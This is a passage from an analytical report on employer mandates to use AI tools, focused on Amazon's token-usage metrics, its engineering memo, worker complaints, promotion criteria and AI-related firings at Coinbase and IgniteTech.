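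Waiting can also help, because a later adopter can copy what worked and skip what didn't. But a company that holds off entirely will have nobody who knows how to use the tools when it needs them. The competitive argument is therefore a good reason for a company to learn early, across many kinds of work, but a much weaker reason to demand the same usage from every employee.

### Employers that also sell AI

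Several of these advocates profit when other people use AI. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Fortune (2026), and much of it came from chips for AI data centres. When Huang says that engineers should use $250,000 worth of tokens, he is recommending something that creates demand for his company's products. Writer sells AI software, so its heavy user was also demonstrating what the company sells.

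Bosworth's interest is less direct, but he has a personal reason to want investors to believe that AI spending pays. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta was spending up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that Bosworth stood to earn up to $921 million from stock options if the company reached a valuation of $9 trillion by 2031.

Amazon's position is more mixed. It sells AI through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and holds the stake in Anthropic that contributed so much to its recent profits. But it also bears the computing cost when its staff inflate their usage. Internal use can give it experience and a good advertisement. In TechRadar's *In an era of times of great change*, the AWS vice-president Swami Sivasubramanian said that Quick, an AI assistant the company sells, had over 400,000 users at Amazon alone. His sales pitch also included a point similar to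 Luria's about habits, criticising people who do the same thing as yesterday and hope for a different outcome.

In that pitch, AWS tells customers to judge AI by business results, not token counts. Knight (2026) reported in *Forget tokens* that Colleen Aubrey, another AWS executive, said business leaders care about resolution rates (the share of customers' problems a company resolves) and inventory turns (how often it sells through its stock). Yet some of Amazon's own engineers had been competing to use the most tokens.

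Executives' financial interest in AI makes their unverifiable claims, such as Bosworth's multiple, less persuasive. It doesn't make the claims false, and the executives closest to AI may know more about it. Luria's observation about habits is less affected, because his firm doesn't sell AI tools and anyone who has watched an office change its software can judge it. An AI seller's admission that usage figures are unreliable is more credible than its praise for them, because the admission goes against its financial interest. Amazon made such an admission in the autumn.

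### Amazon's memo to its engineers

The admission came in the engineering guidelines that Amazon posted on its website on 27 October 2026. Amazon had circulated them internally as a memo in September, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and distinguished engineer in Amazon's stores division, signed the memo. It accompanied a revised description of the software engineer's role, which senior engineering leaders had based on observations of Amazon's most successful engineers.

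According to the memo, long-term outcomes are the best measure of work. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) explains that Amazon had in some cases relied on substitutes because outcomes arrive late and are hard to isolate. These included input metrics, such as tokens used and the share of people who have adopted AI tools, and throughput metrics, such as the number of code changes and reviews. "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are," the memo says. It warns that turning them into targets can raise costs and add complexity, and that tokenmaxxing conflicts with frugality, one of Amazon's leadership principles.

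The memo then defends the input metrics, saying that they have correlated well with "the outputs that matter" and that Amazon's engineering leaders expect this to continue for some time. It says engineers may therefore use them "with care and judgement" when they think about their careers and their organisation's performance. In May, Amazon had said that it did not encourage using token counts to measure developers' performance. The two positions are compatible if the figures only inform discussion, but the mention of careers makes that harder to believe. Tilo points out that the memo doesn't say whether the metrics enter formal reviews or promotion decisions.

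Managers get more specific advice, which is to find out why AI isn't working well at the 10th percentile of adoption (the point that only a tenth of the group falls below) and to check whether heavy use at the 90th percentile brings a matching gain in delivery. Tilo and Infobae describe this as a comparison of teams, but Osmonbekov describes a comparison of AI users within teams. In Osmonbekov's version, an engineer near the bottom would have to answer for low use alone rather than with their team.

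The check on heavy users clearly improves on Kirorank, which gave badges for high activity regardless of the results. The memo also gives non-adopters some protection. If current AI tools don't help with an engineer's work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons, share them with peers, take them to a manager and work on solutions. According to Infobae, managers have "sufficient understanding" only if they have used the tools for real work and can name one task where AI helped and one where it didn't. That experience makes them less likely to mistake low usage for laziness.

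Infobae's columnist thinks the memo puts engineers in an awkward position, because it calls the metrics disconnected from what matters but says anyone near the bottom will still be questioned. The complaint is fair, but asking about low use is reasonable as long as managers accept "it doesn't help here" as an answer. No outlet has yet reported how managers have responded.

### Testing the correlation

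The memo's defence of usage metrics depends on a correlation between AI use and "the outputs that matter", but the published extracts don't define those outputs or give the coefficient or the number of teams. Amazon may well have found a strong correlation, but that wouldn't by itself show that AI use caused the better results.

Abler teams may simply have adopted AI first. Suppose that AI has no effect at all, that strong teams ship 20 changes a month and weaker teams ship 10, and that 80% of engineers on the strong teams use AI each week against 40% on the weaker ones. AI use would then correlate perfectly with output without having produced any of it. More generally, suppose that a team's output depends on its AI use and its ability:

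output = a + b × AI use + c × ability + chance

Here b is the true effect of AI use and c is the effect of ability. An analyst who compares teams without measuring ability will estimate the effect of AI as b + c × d, where d is the average rise in ability with each extra unit of AI use. If more able teams use more AI, c × d is positive and the comparison overstates the effect of AI.

Amazon shows signs of such selection. *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how the desktop version of Quick began. An employee named Thomas spent all night building a prototype with Kiro. Colleagues who saw it the next day asked how they could help, and within a week a vice-president fully supported the project. A team of volunteers with executive backing would probably have done well with older tools too, though perhaps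 not as quickly.

The kind of work also matters. Liam Greenamyre, who manages developer products at AWS, argues in RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) that making tasks verifiable does more than anything else to help coding agents succeed. When tests can show immediately whether code works, an agent can correct itself. Teams with such work have good reason to use AI heavily, and they may already have been faster than others. Stanley's team, which works on Amazon's mobile shopping apps, was moving old code into the modern languages Swift and Kotlin, partly because their stricter checks give agents clearer feedback. It also began settling designs in a single conversation of up to an hour instead of over days or weeks. Both changes could also speed up human programmers, so AI can't be credited with the whole gain.

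Causation could also run the other way. A team preparing a big launch has more code to write, so it will use more tokens.

The definition of output is also a problem. If it means code changes, the memo itself lists those as a flawed metric. Agents produce code changes by using tokens, so the two numbers would tend to rise together even if nobody needed the code. Amazon's other measure, normalised deployments, could tie output to AI use even more directly. Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. On that description, an engineer who writes equally useful code by hand would not count. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (2026), a critique of token metrics, calls the measure "directionally right" but a first guess.

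"Feature velocity" is a better candidate measure. Marc Brooker, a vice-president at AWS, told CNBC that the company looks at product launches and successful changes in production, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Those are closer to what customers receive, though if two teams launched the same internal tool, it would still count as two launches.

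Part of the memo's claim is also close to true by definition. Tilo quotes the memo as describing teams and individuals as "falling behind" if they neither adopt AI nor raise their output metrics. A team whose metrics stay flat while others' rise falls behind on those metrics whether or not it uses AI.

It would favour Amazon if the correlation between token use and useful output stayed strong while employees were padding their Kirorank scores. Pointless tasks add tokens without adding useful output, so they should weaken the correlation. If they didn't, this tokenmaxxing may have been small compared with the real work, although that still wouldn't show that AI caused the gains.

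### What would settle the question

Amazon probably has some of the necessary data already. It could check how much its "frontier teams", the memo's name for those that have embraced AI the most, were delivering before they adopted the tools. It could then compare their improvement with that of other teams over the same period:

effect = (frontier teams after − before) − (other teams after − before)

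This removes any lasting difference in ability, but the result would still be misleading if the frontier teams had already been improving faster, or if they took on easier projects when they adopted AI.

A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Amazon could hardly take AI away from half its engineers, but it could randomly choose which teams to push to use it. Those teams would get a usage target and training, while the rest would keep the same tools without either. Amazon would then compare all the teams in each group, including those that ignored the target, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem.

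Such a trial would also test the employers' case more directly than the correlation does. Pressure is aimed at people who don't yet use AI, and they may gain less than the enthusiasts who started early. Suppose the push raised weekly use from 60% to 80% of engineers and average output by 2%. If the push affected output only by getting more people to use AI, dividing 2% by the 20 percentage points of added use gives an average gain of about 10% for the engineers who started using AI because of the push. Training that improved programming skills in general would violate that condition, so Amazon would need a third group that received the training but had no target.

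The choice of outcomes would matter as much as the design. Amazon would have to set them in advance and include the cost of tokens, production failures, time spent reviewing and fixing code, and whether customers were still using a feature a year later. It should also test how well engineers understand their own systems, because a count of launches would not reveal a loss of understanding until something broke. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* cites an Anthropic study from January 2026 in which developers who relied on AI scored 50% on comprehension quizzes, against 67% for those who wrote code by hand, with the largest gap on debugging questions.

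## The workers' case against compulsory AI use

Amazon's October memo lets engineers report that AI tools don't help with their work. Some had been telling journalists this since 2025. Employees also complained that managers were watching who used the tools, that deadlines had tightened, that their jobs were at risk and that AI was harming people outside the company. These objections need different remedies. A better coding tool, for example, would answer the complaint about usefulness but increase the threat to jobs.

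### Repairing the AI's work

On 11 March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, based on interviews with more than half a dozen Amazon employees. People Matters' *Amazon employees spend more time fixing AI-generated work* summarises their complaints. Dina, a software developer in New York, said her job had shifted from writing code to fixing Kiro's faulty code. She and many of her colleagues didn't feel it made them much faster. Lisa, a supply chain engineer with more than ten years at Amazon, estimated that the tools worked about one time in three, and said checking and correcting the output often took longer than doing the task herself.

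A tool that works one time in three can still be useful. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes c hours, and the answer is usable with probability p. If the employee discards a bad answer and does the task by hand, the expected time with AI is:

c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only if c is less than p × T. With Lisa's success rate, AI saves time only on tasks where asking and checking take less than a third of the time the work takes by hand. An employee who can choose can use AI only for those tasks, but one who has to use it for everything loses time on the rest. Where checking and correcting an answer takes longer than doing the task by hand, as Lisa said it often did, using AI wastes time even if the corrected answer is right.

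Someone who likes AI can still accept this case against compulsion. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who directs a programme on AI and the future of work at Emory University, told the Guardian that employees are often best placed to judge which tools help them. Luria's point about habits is a partial answer, because people who have barely tried a tool can't judge it well, but Dina and Lisa had tried the tools. Their experience dates from early 2026, though, and coding models have improved since, so Lisa's one in three is probably too low for current tools.

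Denny, a software engineer in Amazon's retail division, described how using AI can create work for colleagues that the user may not notice. A colleague reported that an internal agent had saved nearly a week of work on a new feature. Other engineers then left dozens of review comments about errors and inconsistencies, and the feature took at least as long as it would have without the agent. If an agent saves its user four days but eight reviewers each lose half a day, the team saves no time overall.

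Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan replied that the company's hundreds of thousands of corporate employees use AI in different ways, and that the vast majority of teams report significant value from their tools. That could be true even if Dina, Lisa and Denny described their own work accurately. Denny's example also suggests that some teams report value before reviewers have found the mistakes.

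Amazon had its own evidence that AI could cause extra work. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week that March. At least one involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki.

By June, employees were mocking the tools in a Slack channel for memes. Maiberg (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* that they called the AI's output "slop" and joked about Amazon's failed attempt to motivate them to use AI effectively. Google employees shared similar jokes, according to 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks*, so the mockery was not only about Kiro. But people also post memes for fun, so the channel is poor evidence of how many employees found the tools useless.

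Some engineers objected to having to use Kiro, the company's choice of AI tool, and wanted a different one. In an internal forum, about 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Amazon was selling Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, but its own teams needed formal approval to use outside coding tools on live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. In May 2026, Amazon gave way and allowed both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A spokesperson said teams were still mainly using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

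### Watching who uses it

People Matters reports that Amazon gives managers dashboards of AI use and regularly surveys employees about how much they rely on AI. Lisa said that Amazon had also begun asking in promotion documents how employees had used it. She thought the company wanted to keep people who supported its investment in AI.

Recording how often someone opens a company tool is less intrusive than recording their keystrokes. The larger problem is that a manager may misinterpret the record. The dashboard shows that an engineer rarely uses AI, but not whether the engineer never tried it or tried it and sensibly stopped. The promotion question is somewhat fairer because employees can explain themselves, though someone whose best work didn't involve AI will have less to write.

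Daniel Ravid, a researcher at the University of New Mexico, told Scientific American that there is "very little evidence" that monitoring employees in itself makes them more productive. Ravid was talking about workplace monitoring in general. An AI dashboard could still help if managers used it to find out where the tools were failing, as Amazon later told them to do in a memo.

### Shorter deadlines and fewer jobs

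The complaint about deadlines goes back at least to May 2025, when the New York Times reported that some Amazon programmers felt their work was coming to resemble warehouse work. Three Amazon engineers told the newspaper that managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI over the previous year, according to *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* (Haldar). *Some Amazon coders say their jobs resemble warehouse work* (Scheiber, 2025) compared the change with earlier ones in car making and secretarial work, where employers typically kept the jobs but broke them into simple tasks for workers to repeat at speed.

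Jacobs, summarising the article, wrote that engineers often had only a few days to build a website feature that used to take a few weeks, and that teams half their former size had to deliver as much code as before. With so few engineers interviewed, it's unclear how many teams this describes. AI was technically optional, but engineers said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews. A company can therefore make AI hard to refuse by setting deadlines that assume its use.

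Some programmers also found the work less enjoyable and worried about how beginners would learn. Simon Willison, a programmer who likes AI, told the newspaper that when AI writes the code, most of the job is reading it, which is less fun than writing it. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that it had taken him about 15 years to get over his dislike of reading other people's code. One engineer feared that automating memos and software tests would keep junior developers from learning what they need to know for promotion. Amazon replied that it intends AI to augment engineers' expertise, and that collaboration and experimentation remain important. The newspaper also noted that other programmers welcomed the change.

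Expectations had risen further by the end of 2025. A software engineer at Amazon told the Guardian that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", but that the tools didn't make up the difference, according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. LeadDev reported that an engineer in Amazon's cloud division had told WIRED that some colleagues were under pressure to double their productivity with AI or risk losing their jobs.

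Doubling output is difficult even with a good tool. Suppose AI can speed up only half of an engineer's work, and that half then takes half as long. A week's work now takes three-quarters of a week, so output can rise by a third. To double it, the engineer would have to finish the AI-assisted half in no time, or work longer hours and check less. Stanley reported a 4.5-fold increase in releases, which suggests that some teams can do much better, but a target based on those teams would be unreasonable for engineers who spend much of their time on work that AI doesn't speed up.

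Layoffs made these demands more threatening. Amazon had cut about 30,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs by the time of the Guardian's investigation, though the company said AI had not directly driven the cuts. A former employee told the Guardian that once a company automates part of a job, it will ask how much of the job it still needs.

Workers' complaints that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs can both be true. A company can cut a team because it expects AI to make up for the missing people, and if the tool falls short, those who remain have to do the extra work. The tools may also improve enough to replace people later.

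### The open letter

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an advocacy group within the company, connected these complaints in an open letter to Jassy and other senior managers in November 2025. The *AI Open Letter* has more than 1,000 signatures from Amazon employees and 4,000 from outside supporters, by its own count. The signers accuse Amazon of "forcing us to use AI" while it invests in ways to operate with fewer employees. They also complained of "mandates to build AI tools for wasteful use cases" six months before the Financial Times reported on needless AI tasks.

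The employees who signed the letter also complain of higher expected output and shorter timelines, but they cite the New York Times article for this. So the letter is not independent evidence of what happened on those teams, although the signatures suggest that many more employees recognised the description.

Much of the letter concerns harm to people outside Amazon. The signers write that the company's annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019 despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040, and they object to its part in surveillance, deportation and military technology. An employee who holds these views may not want to use AI even when it works perfectly, and a mandate requires them to contribute to something they think is wrong. Padding a usage score would make little sense as a protest for them, since pointless tasks also use electricity.

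The signers make three demands, which appear in full on Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, a page for outside supporters:

- Amazon should power all its data centres with additional local renewable energy, stop building custom AI that helps oil and gas companies drill faster, and publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments.
- Working groups of non-managers should have "significant ownership" over how their organisations use AI, whether they use it at all, and how they carry out any AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes.
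- Amazon should not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

Only the demand for working groups deals with compulsory use. It would give employees a collective say but no individual right to refuse, so a group could vote for a tool that one of its members finds useless. Amazon would probably object that the groups would have power over staffing without being responsible for the budget.

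Amazon's spokesperson Brad Glasser answered the climate criticism by pointing to two nuclear power agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. Fortune (2025), which published the statement, also reported that Amazon's emissions had risen 6% the previous year, partly because it was building data centres so quickly.

Some members of the group have criticised Amazon under their own names. Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand, both software engineers at the company, spoke in favour of regulating local data centres at a Seattle hearing in June 2026. Schloesser contrasted Amazon's $200 billion of capital spending with its 30,000 layoffs (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Big Tech is desperate’*). Amazon said it respected its colleagues' right to voice their opinions and had no plans to build data centres within the city limits. The engineers' reported remarks were about layoffs and data centres, not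 compulsory AI use. Nearly all the complaints about compulsory use come from people whose full names the press has not published.

### Why employees pad their scores

Fortune (2026) described Amazon's tokenmaxxers as "more resistant" than those at other companies, and Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) named pressure as the cause in its headline. But people can also pad their scores to beat their colleagues, or because they don't care about the measure and want managers to leave them alone. These motives should produce different behaviour:

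| Motive | Who would pad the most | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | People who already oppose the mandate | Dropping the mandate |
| Fear | People with low scores or a warning from a manager | A promise, which they believe, that scores don't affect careers |
| Competitiveness | People near the top of the ranking | Hiding or closing the ranking |
| Indifference | People who can automate the padding easily | Making it more trouble than it's worth |

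Amazon may already have data that would help distinguish the motives for padding. When it restricted team-wide token statistics to employees and their managers, it removed most of the audience for competition, but managers, whom a fearful employee would want to impress, could still see the numbers. If padding then fell sharply, competitiveness was probably the main motive, whereas fear or indifference is more likely if it continued. Amazon would have to separate padding from real work, perhaps by counting agent tasks whose output nobody opened. The closure of Kirorank would be a less useful test, because Treadwell told staff to stop wasting tokens that same week.

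The published evidence points to both fear and competitiveness among employees. Some told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranks, and one did so after management said they weren't using AI enough. Kirorank's badges gave people a reason to compete. Indifference may be common but is hard to find in news stories, since people who don't care about a ranking have little reason to call a reporter.

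The evidence that employees padded their numbers in protest is weaker. Padding gives managers the high numbers they seem to want, and employees who wanted to object already had an open letter and a channel full of memes. The Amazon employee who boasted on Blind of setting sub-agents on a manager's messages came closest to protest, but was mocking the manager and didn't mention a mandate.

### Contracts and lawsuits

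American film and television writers have an explicit right to refuse to use generative AI. Under the contract that the Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiated in 2023, "a writer cannot be forced to use a generative AI program", according to Written By, the guild's magazine. The 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 AI protections and runs until 1 May 2030, according to the WGA's summary. It also sets payments for programmes on Amazon's streaming service. A writer on an Amazon series can therefore refuse to use generative AI, while the coverage of Amazon's software engineers mentions no comparable right.

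Other unions have won a say over whether a tool is introduced at all. The union contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The NEA, an American teachers' union, reported that college staff in Spokane, Washington, left new AI features in their online learning system switched off because management hadn't first held the discussion their contract required. These clauses can delay or prevent a mandate, but they may not protect an employee who objects after the union has agreed to a tool.

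The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios that between 85 and 90 of its contracts had explicit AI provisions. Not all of these provisions are about refusing to use AI, so probably far fewer contracts give workers that right. A New York Times employee told the NewsGuild in an interview that management was "pushing hard for us to use" an AI assistant called Glean, though the employee also thought AI made a lot of sense for some work.

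Few programmers can rely on a union contract. Unions represent 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2% of all workers. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, described a "large groundswell" of organising among technology workers, who had realised that even good engineers can lose their jobs overnight.

Fortune (2026) reported that 26 employees sued Meta in July 2026, alleging that it had used AI systems to choose people for layoffs and had disproportionately selected those on medical, parental or family leave. The suit does not directly challenge a mandate to use AI, but the employees also allege that Meta evaluated them by their AI adoption and token use, according to Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims*. An employee on leave uses no tokens, so such a measure would count against them unless Meta adjusted for absence.

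Meta denies that it used AI to make the decisions. Even if that is true, managers could have looked at token counts themselves. In July, Judge William Orrick declined to give the employees immediate relief because they lacked the evidence to disprove Meta's account, but he wanted more fact-finding (Courthouse News, *No immediate relief for Meta workers claiming AI fired them*). *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that in August Orrick doubted they would win a preliminary injunction and thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration. Even if the employees won, the case might do little for someone who simply didn't want to use AI.

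### How representative the critics are

The employees who spoke to the Guardian, the New York Times and WIRED about AI at work are a tiny fraction of Amazon's corporate staff. The 1,000 or more employees who signed the open letter would make up only about 0.3% of that staff even if they all had corporate jobs. The request for Claude Code drew about 1,500 endorsements, though asking for a better tool on an internal forum takes less courage than signing a public letter criticising one's employer.

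Unhappy employees also have more reason to contact a journalist. If a tenth of the staff were unhappy with AI and were 20 times as likely as everyone else to speak to one, they would make up more than two-thirds of those who spoke. But some critics stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs, so the small number of signatures doesn't prove that everyone else is content.

The sources also overlap. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice cited the New York Times article in its letter and also supplied a spokesperson whom the newspaper quoted, as Jacobs shows. Some employees may have talked to more than one newsroom.

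The interviews are better evidence of how a mandate can go wrong than of how often it does. Denny's account of the review comments describes a real risk, even if most teams never experience it. The March outage and the retail team's memo about duplicate tools also support the complaint that Amazon's AI tools sometimes create extra work.

MacLachlan's statement that the vast majority of teams get significant value is the only claim in this coverage about what most Amazon staff think. The reports of it include no survey question, response rate or percentage. Employees who feel they have to look enthusiastic about AI may not answer their employer frankly, so an anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff, run by someone outside the company, would be more convincing.

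## Is AI use compulsory, and are people fired for refusing?

Employers' rules, and what employers do to people who ignore them, are better evidence of how far AI use is compulsory than anonymous complaints, which can show that some employees feel forced to use it. "Compulsory" could mean anything from a manager's hint to dismissal, so the table separates five degrees of pressure by what could happen to a non-adopter, an employee who doesn't use the AI tools that the employer wants used.

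| Step | What the employer does | What a non-adopter risks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Provides and recommends AI tools | Nothing official |
| Group target | Sets a share of a team or division that should use AI | Questions from a manager whose group is below the target |
| Individual quota | Sets a minimum amount of AI use for each person | A recorded failure to meet a requirement |
| Criterion in reviews or promotions | Counts AI use when judging someone's work | A lower rating, less pay or a missed promotion |
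| Dismissal | Removes people who don't use AI | The job |

Employers can skip steps, for example by asking about AI use in promotion reviews without setting a quota. An employee who falls behind colleagues who use AI can also be fired for poor performance, under rules that don't mention AI.

### What "no central mandate" leaves out at Amazon

Amazon told PYMNTS in May that it had no central mandate for teams to use AI tools. Individual teams decide how they use AI and how they measure that use, Mint reported when Kirorank closed, so a director could require a whole department to use AI without making Amazon's statement false. In June, Tech Newsday paraphrased Amazon as saying that it does not require teams to use AI tools at all. This stronger claim is harder to reconcile with what other outlets had reported about two of the company's divisions.

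In April 2026, Business Insider used an internal document to describe AI adoption in Amazon's retail division. The division was guiding more than 2,100 engineering teams to build AI into their work, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. About 60% of the teams had adopted AI practices by February, and the company expected 80% to do so over time. The document includes the line "Set clear adoption and engagement targets." The S-Team, Amazon's most senior leadership group, was tracking progress.

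This is a group target that came from far above any single team. It may not be the 80% target in the Financial Times report, which counts developers who use AI each week. The retail figure appears to count teams, and a team could qualify as an adopter even if some of its members never use the tools.

The same document records engineers' complaints about centrally driven mandates, which Amazon said in May it didn't have. It also says the division was moving from strict mandates towards more collaborative methods and giving teams more choice of tools. Amazon may therefore have been describing its position after that change, though the change suggests that the earlier approach was fairly strict. The company's reply to Business Insider was narrower than its reply to PYMNTS. It said that it did not centrally mandate *specific* AI tools, but a company can let engineers choose among several tools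 and still expect them to use one.

The division's productivity goals may put more pressure on engineers than its adoption target. The division expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams were aiming for a tenfold gain in output. These goals make AI as hard to refuse as it was under the deadlines that engineers had described to the New York Times a year earlier.

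The written principles for AI engineering in Amazon's retail division give little protection to an engineer who doesn't want to use AI. Amazon could point to their statement that the best approach to a problem will sometimes require AI, "but not always". But as quoted in Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'* (2026), the principles read mostly as promises from the people building AI systems to the teams that will receive them. They cover which technology goes into a product, not whether a programmer may decline to use a coding assistant.

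### AI in Amazon's promotion reviews

The strongest evidence that AI use can affect a career at Amazon comes from The Information's *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*, published in February 2026. Two people familiar with the tracking said that Clarity, the internal system that Clubic later mentioned, records how often employees use AI tools and how often they come to the office. At least some managers can see which AI tools each person uses, according to *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*, a repost of the article's text.

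In one unit, the supply chain optimisation technology team, everyone up for promotion must now describe how they used AI to "innovate, improve customer experiences, or enhance operational efficiency", with examples and measurable results. The unit had previously asked this only of candidates for posts above a middle-management grade. Matt Taddy, the vice-president in charge, extended the requirement to everyone in a memo that Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* dates to July 2025. Candidates who are already managers must also show how they delivered results "while reducing or not growing headcount".

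The unit is therefore on the fourth step of the ladder. A candidate who has not used AI can still answer, but will have nothing to write under the heading.

The report doesn't show that Clarity's counts affect anyone's rating. The questions require written examples, so someone who used AI twice to good effect could answer better than someone who used it all day. Newspapers that retold the story obscured this distinction. Dong-Ilbo's *3만 명 해고한 아마존, 직원 AI 사용 현황 추적해 인사평가 반영* (2026) ("Amazon, which laid off 30,000, tracks staff's AI use and reflects it in personnel reviews") presents the tracking data as part of evaluations across the company, with the supply chain team as an example. The Information did write that Amazon was among the companies that consider AI use in pay and promotions, but its detailed evidence concerns promotions in that one team.

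Amazon didn't dispute the link to reviews. A spokesperson told The Information that the company focuses on AI adoption and sharing good practice "whether that's during a review process or throughout the year". Three months later, Amazon told staff that token statistics would not count in evaluations. That assurance didn't cover written accounts of AI use, but an employee could reasonably have taken away only that AI use matters.

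It is unclear how far the practice extends. Lisa, who told the Guardian that promotion documents now include questions about AI, was a supply chain engineer and may have worked in the same unit. If she did, her account isn't evidence that the practice has spread. Particle News, a news summary site, reports that managers at Amazon Web Services follow engineers' AI use on a live dashboard, and that adoption can influence promotions there even though it isn't formally scored in reviews. If that is right, AI use can affect promotions in at least two parts of the company.

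An Amazon employee quoted by the newsletter Big Technology said that if teammates used AI for their documents and the employee didn't, "I'll just end up in Focus", Amazon's system for managing poor performers. This is a fear, and the quotation doesn't describe anyone it has happened to. But it shows how a company could push out people who don't use AI without any rule requiring it, by judging them against colleagues who do.

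Amazon as a whole therefore sits on the second step, with some parts on the fourth. The reporting doesn't describe any individual quota or identify anyone Amazon dismissed for avoiding AI. The phrase "no central mandate" may be literally accurate, but it omits most of what employees would want to know before deciding whether to ignore the tools.

### Quotas and reviews at other companies

Google seems to have quotas like those Futurism attributed to Amazon. Some of its sales teams have weekly quotas for using internal AI tools that record calls and take notes, employees said, according to Particle News. The summary doesn't make clear whether each salesperson has to meet the quota or only the team. Managers have also told non-technical staff that they are expected to use AI, and that reviews may take it into account at the manager's discretion. The effect of this rule is hard to assess from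 outside, because one manager may ignore it while another lowers someone's rating.

Julia Liuson, a senior executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that AI had become essential in every role and at every level. She added that whether and how employees use it should be an important part of judging their performance, Asia Business Daily reported. Microsoft has also told some employees to generate more of their code with its own AI tools, according to The Information.

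Shopify counts AI use in performance reviews, according to Jacobs, in keeping with the "baseline expectation" that Toby Lütke set out in a 2025 memo. Osmonbekov reported that Lütke later complained about "slop grenades", so Shopify apparently objects to employees using AI badly as well as to their not using it. Lütke's complaint gave no sign that employees could now opt out.

The consulting firm Accenture has started tracking how often employees log in to AI tools, and has told staff that promotion to senior levels requires "regular adoption". Of these companies, Accenture is the most explicit about the consequence of not complying, but employees who don't want a senior post lose nothing under its rule. Logins are an even cruder measure than tokens, since an employee can log in every morning and then do nothing with the tool.

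Meta has made seemingly conflicting statements about whether AI use counts in performance reviews. In January 2026 it told employees that reviews and bonuses would weigh several metrics, including generating code with AI tools, The Information reported. In July, responding to a lawsuit by 26 employees it had selected for layoffs, Meta denied that AI usage was a basis for performance reviews, according to *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

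Meta may have dropped the January plan, or it may count code written with AI as output rather than as AI usage. The distinction would matter little to an engineer who writes all their code by hand, because they would score zero on the January metric.

All of these employers are technology companies except Accenture, a consultancy, and several sell AI. Their policies don't show what a hospital, a school or a building firm expects of its staff.

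### Coinbase's setup deadline

Coinbase is the best-known case of a company firing people over an AI mandate. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive who fired them, described the firings on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, saying of AI use, "I mandated it."

Coinbase's mandate required less than most retellings suggest. Engineers only had to "onboard" by the end of the week, which meant getting set up with the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the CEO recalling that he told them, "You don't have to use it every day yet until we do some training." He said some of those he called to the Saturday meeting had a good reason for missing the deadline, but "some of them didn't, and they got fired".

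Armstrong didn't say whether the engineers he fired had refused on principle, had thought the tools were poor or had not got round to using them. Fortune's headline said that he fired "those who wouldn't", which implies that they refused, but his own words don't establish that.

Armstrong also didn't say how many people were fired, only that they were "some" of those at one Saturday meeting. Coinbase didn't immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, and the coverage includes no account from an engineer who was there. Armstrong had little reason to invent firings that brought him criticism for heavy-handedness, but he had some reason to dramatize the story because he was telling it to show how seriously he took AI.

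Coinbase announced a much larger cut in May 2026, of 14% of its staff. Fortune (2026) retold the earlier firings in its article about the layoffs, so readers could easily confuse the two. Armstrong said the later cut was partly meant to remove layers of management, and that AI now let engineers ship work in days. Even employees who had used the assistants diligently could lose their jobs in such a cut.

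### IgniteTech's replacement of its staff

IgniteTech's case is larger and better documented. The software company replaced nearly 80% of its staff between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Lichtenberg reported that Fortune had reviewed headcount figures that support this. The chief executive, Eric Vaughan, spoke of hundreds of employees but declined to give an exact number.

Vaughan's account is the only evidence for why people left. He said some employees flatly refused to use AI, "and so we said goodbye to those people". But headcount figures can't show how many of the hundreds who left had refused. Some may have resigned or tried the tools and struggled, and others may have lost their place when IgniteTech reorganised every division to report to its AI organisation. The claim that 80% were fired for refusing AI is Vaughan's interpretation of the fact that nearly 80% of staff were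 replaced.

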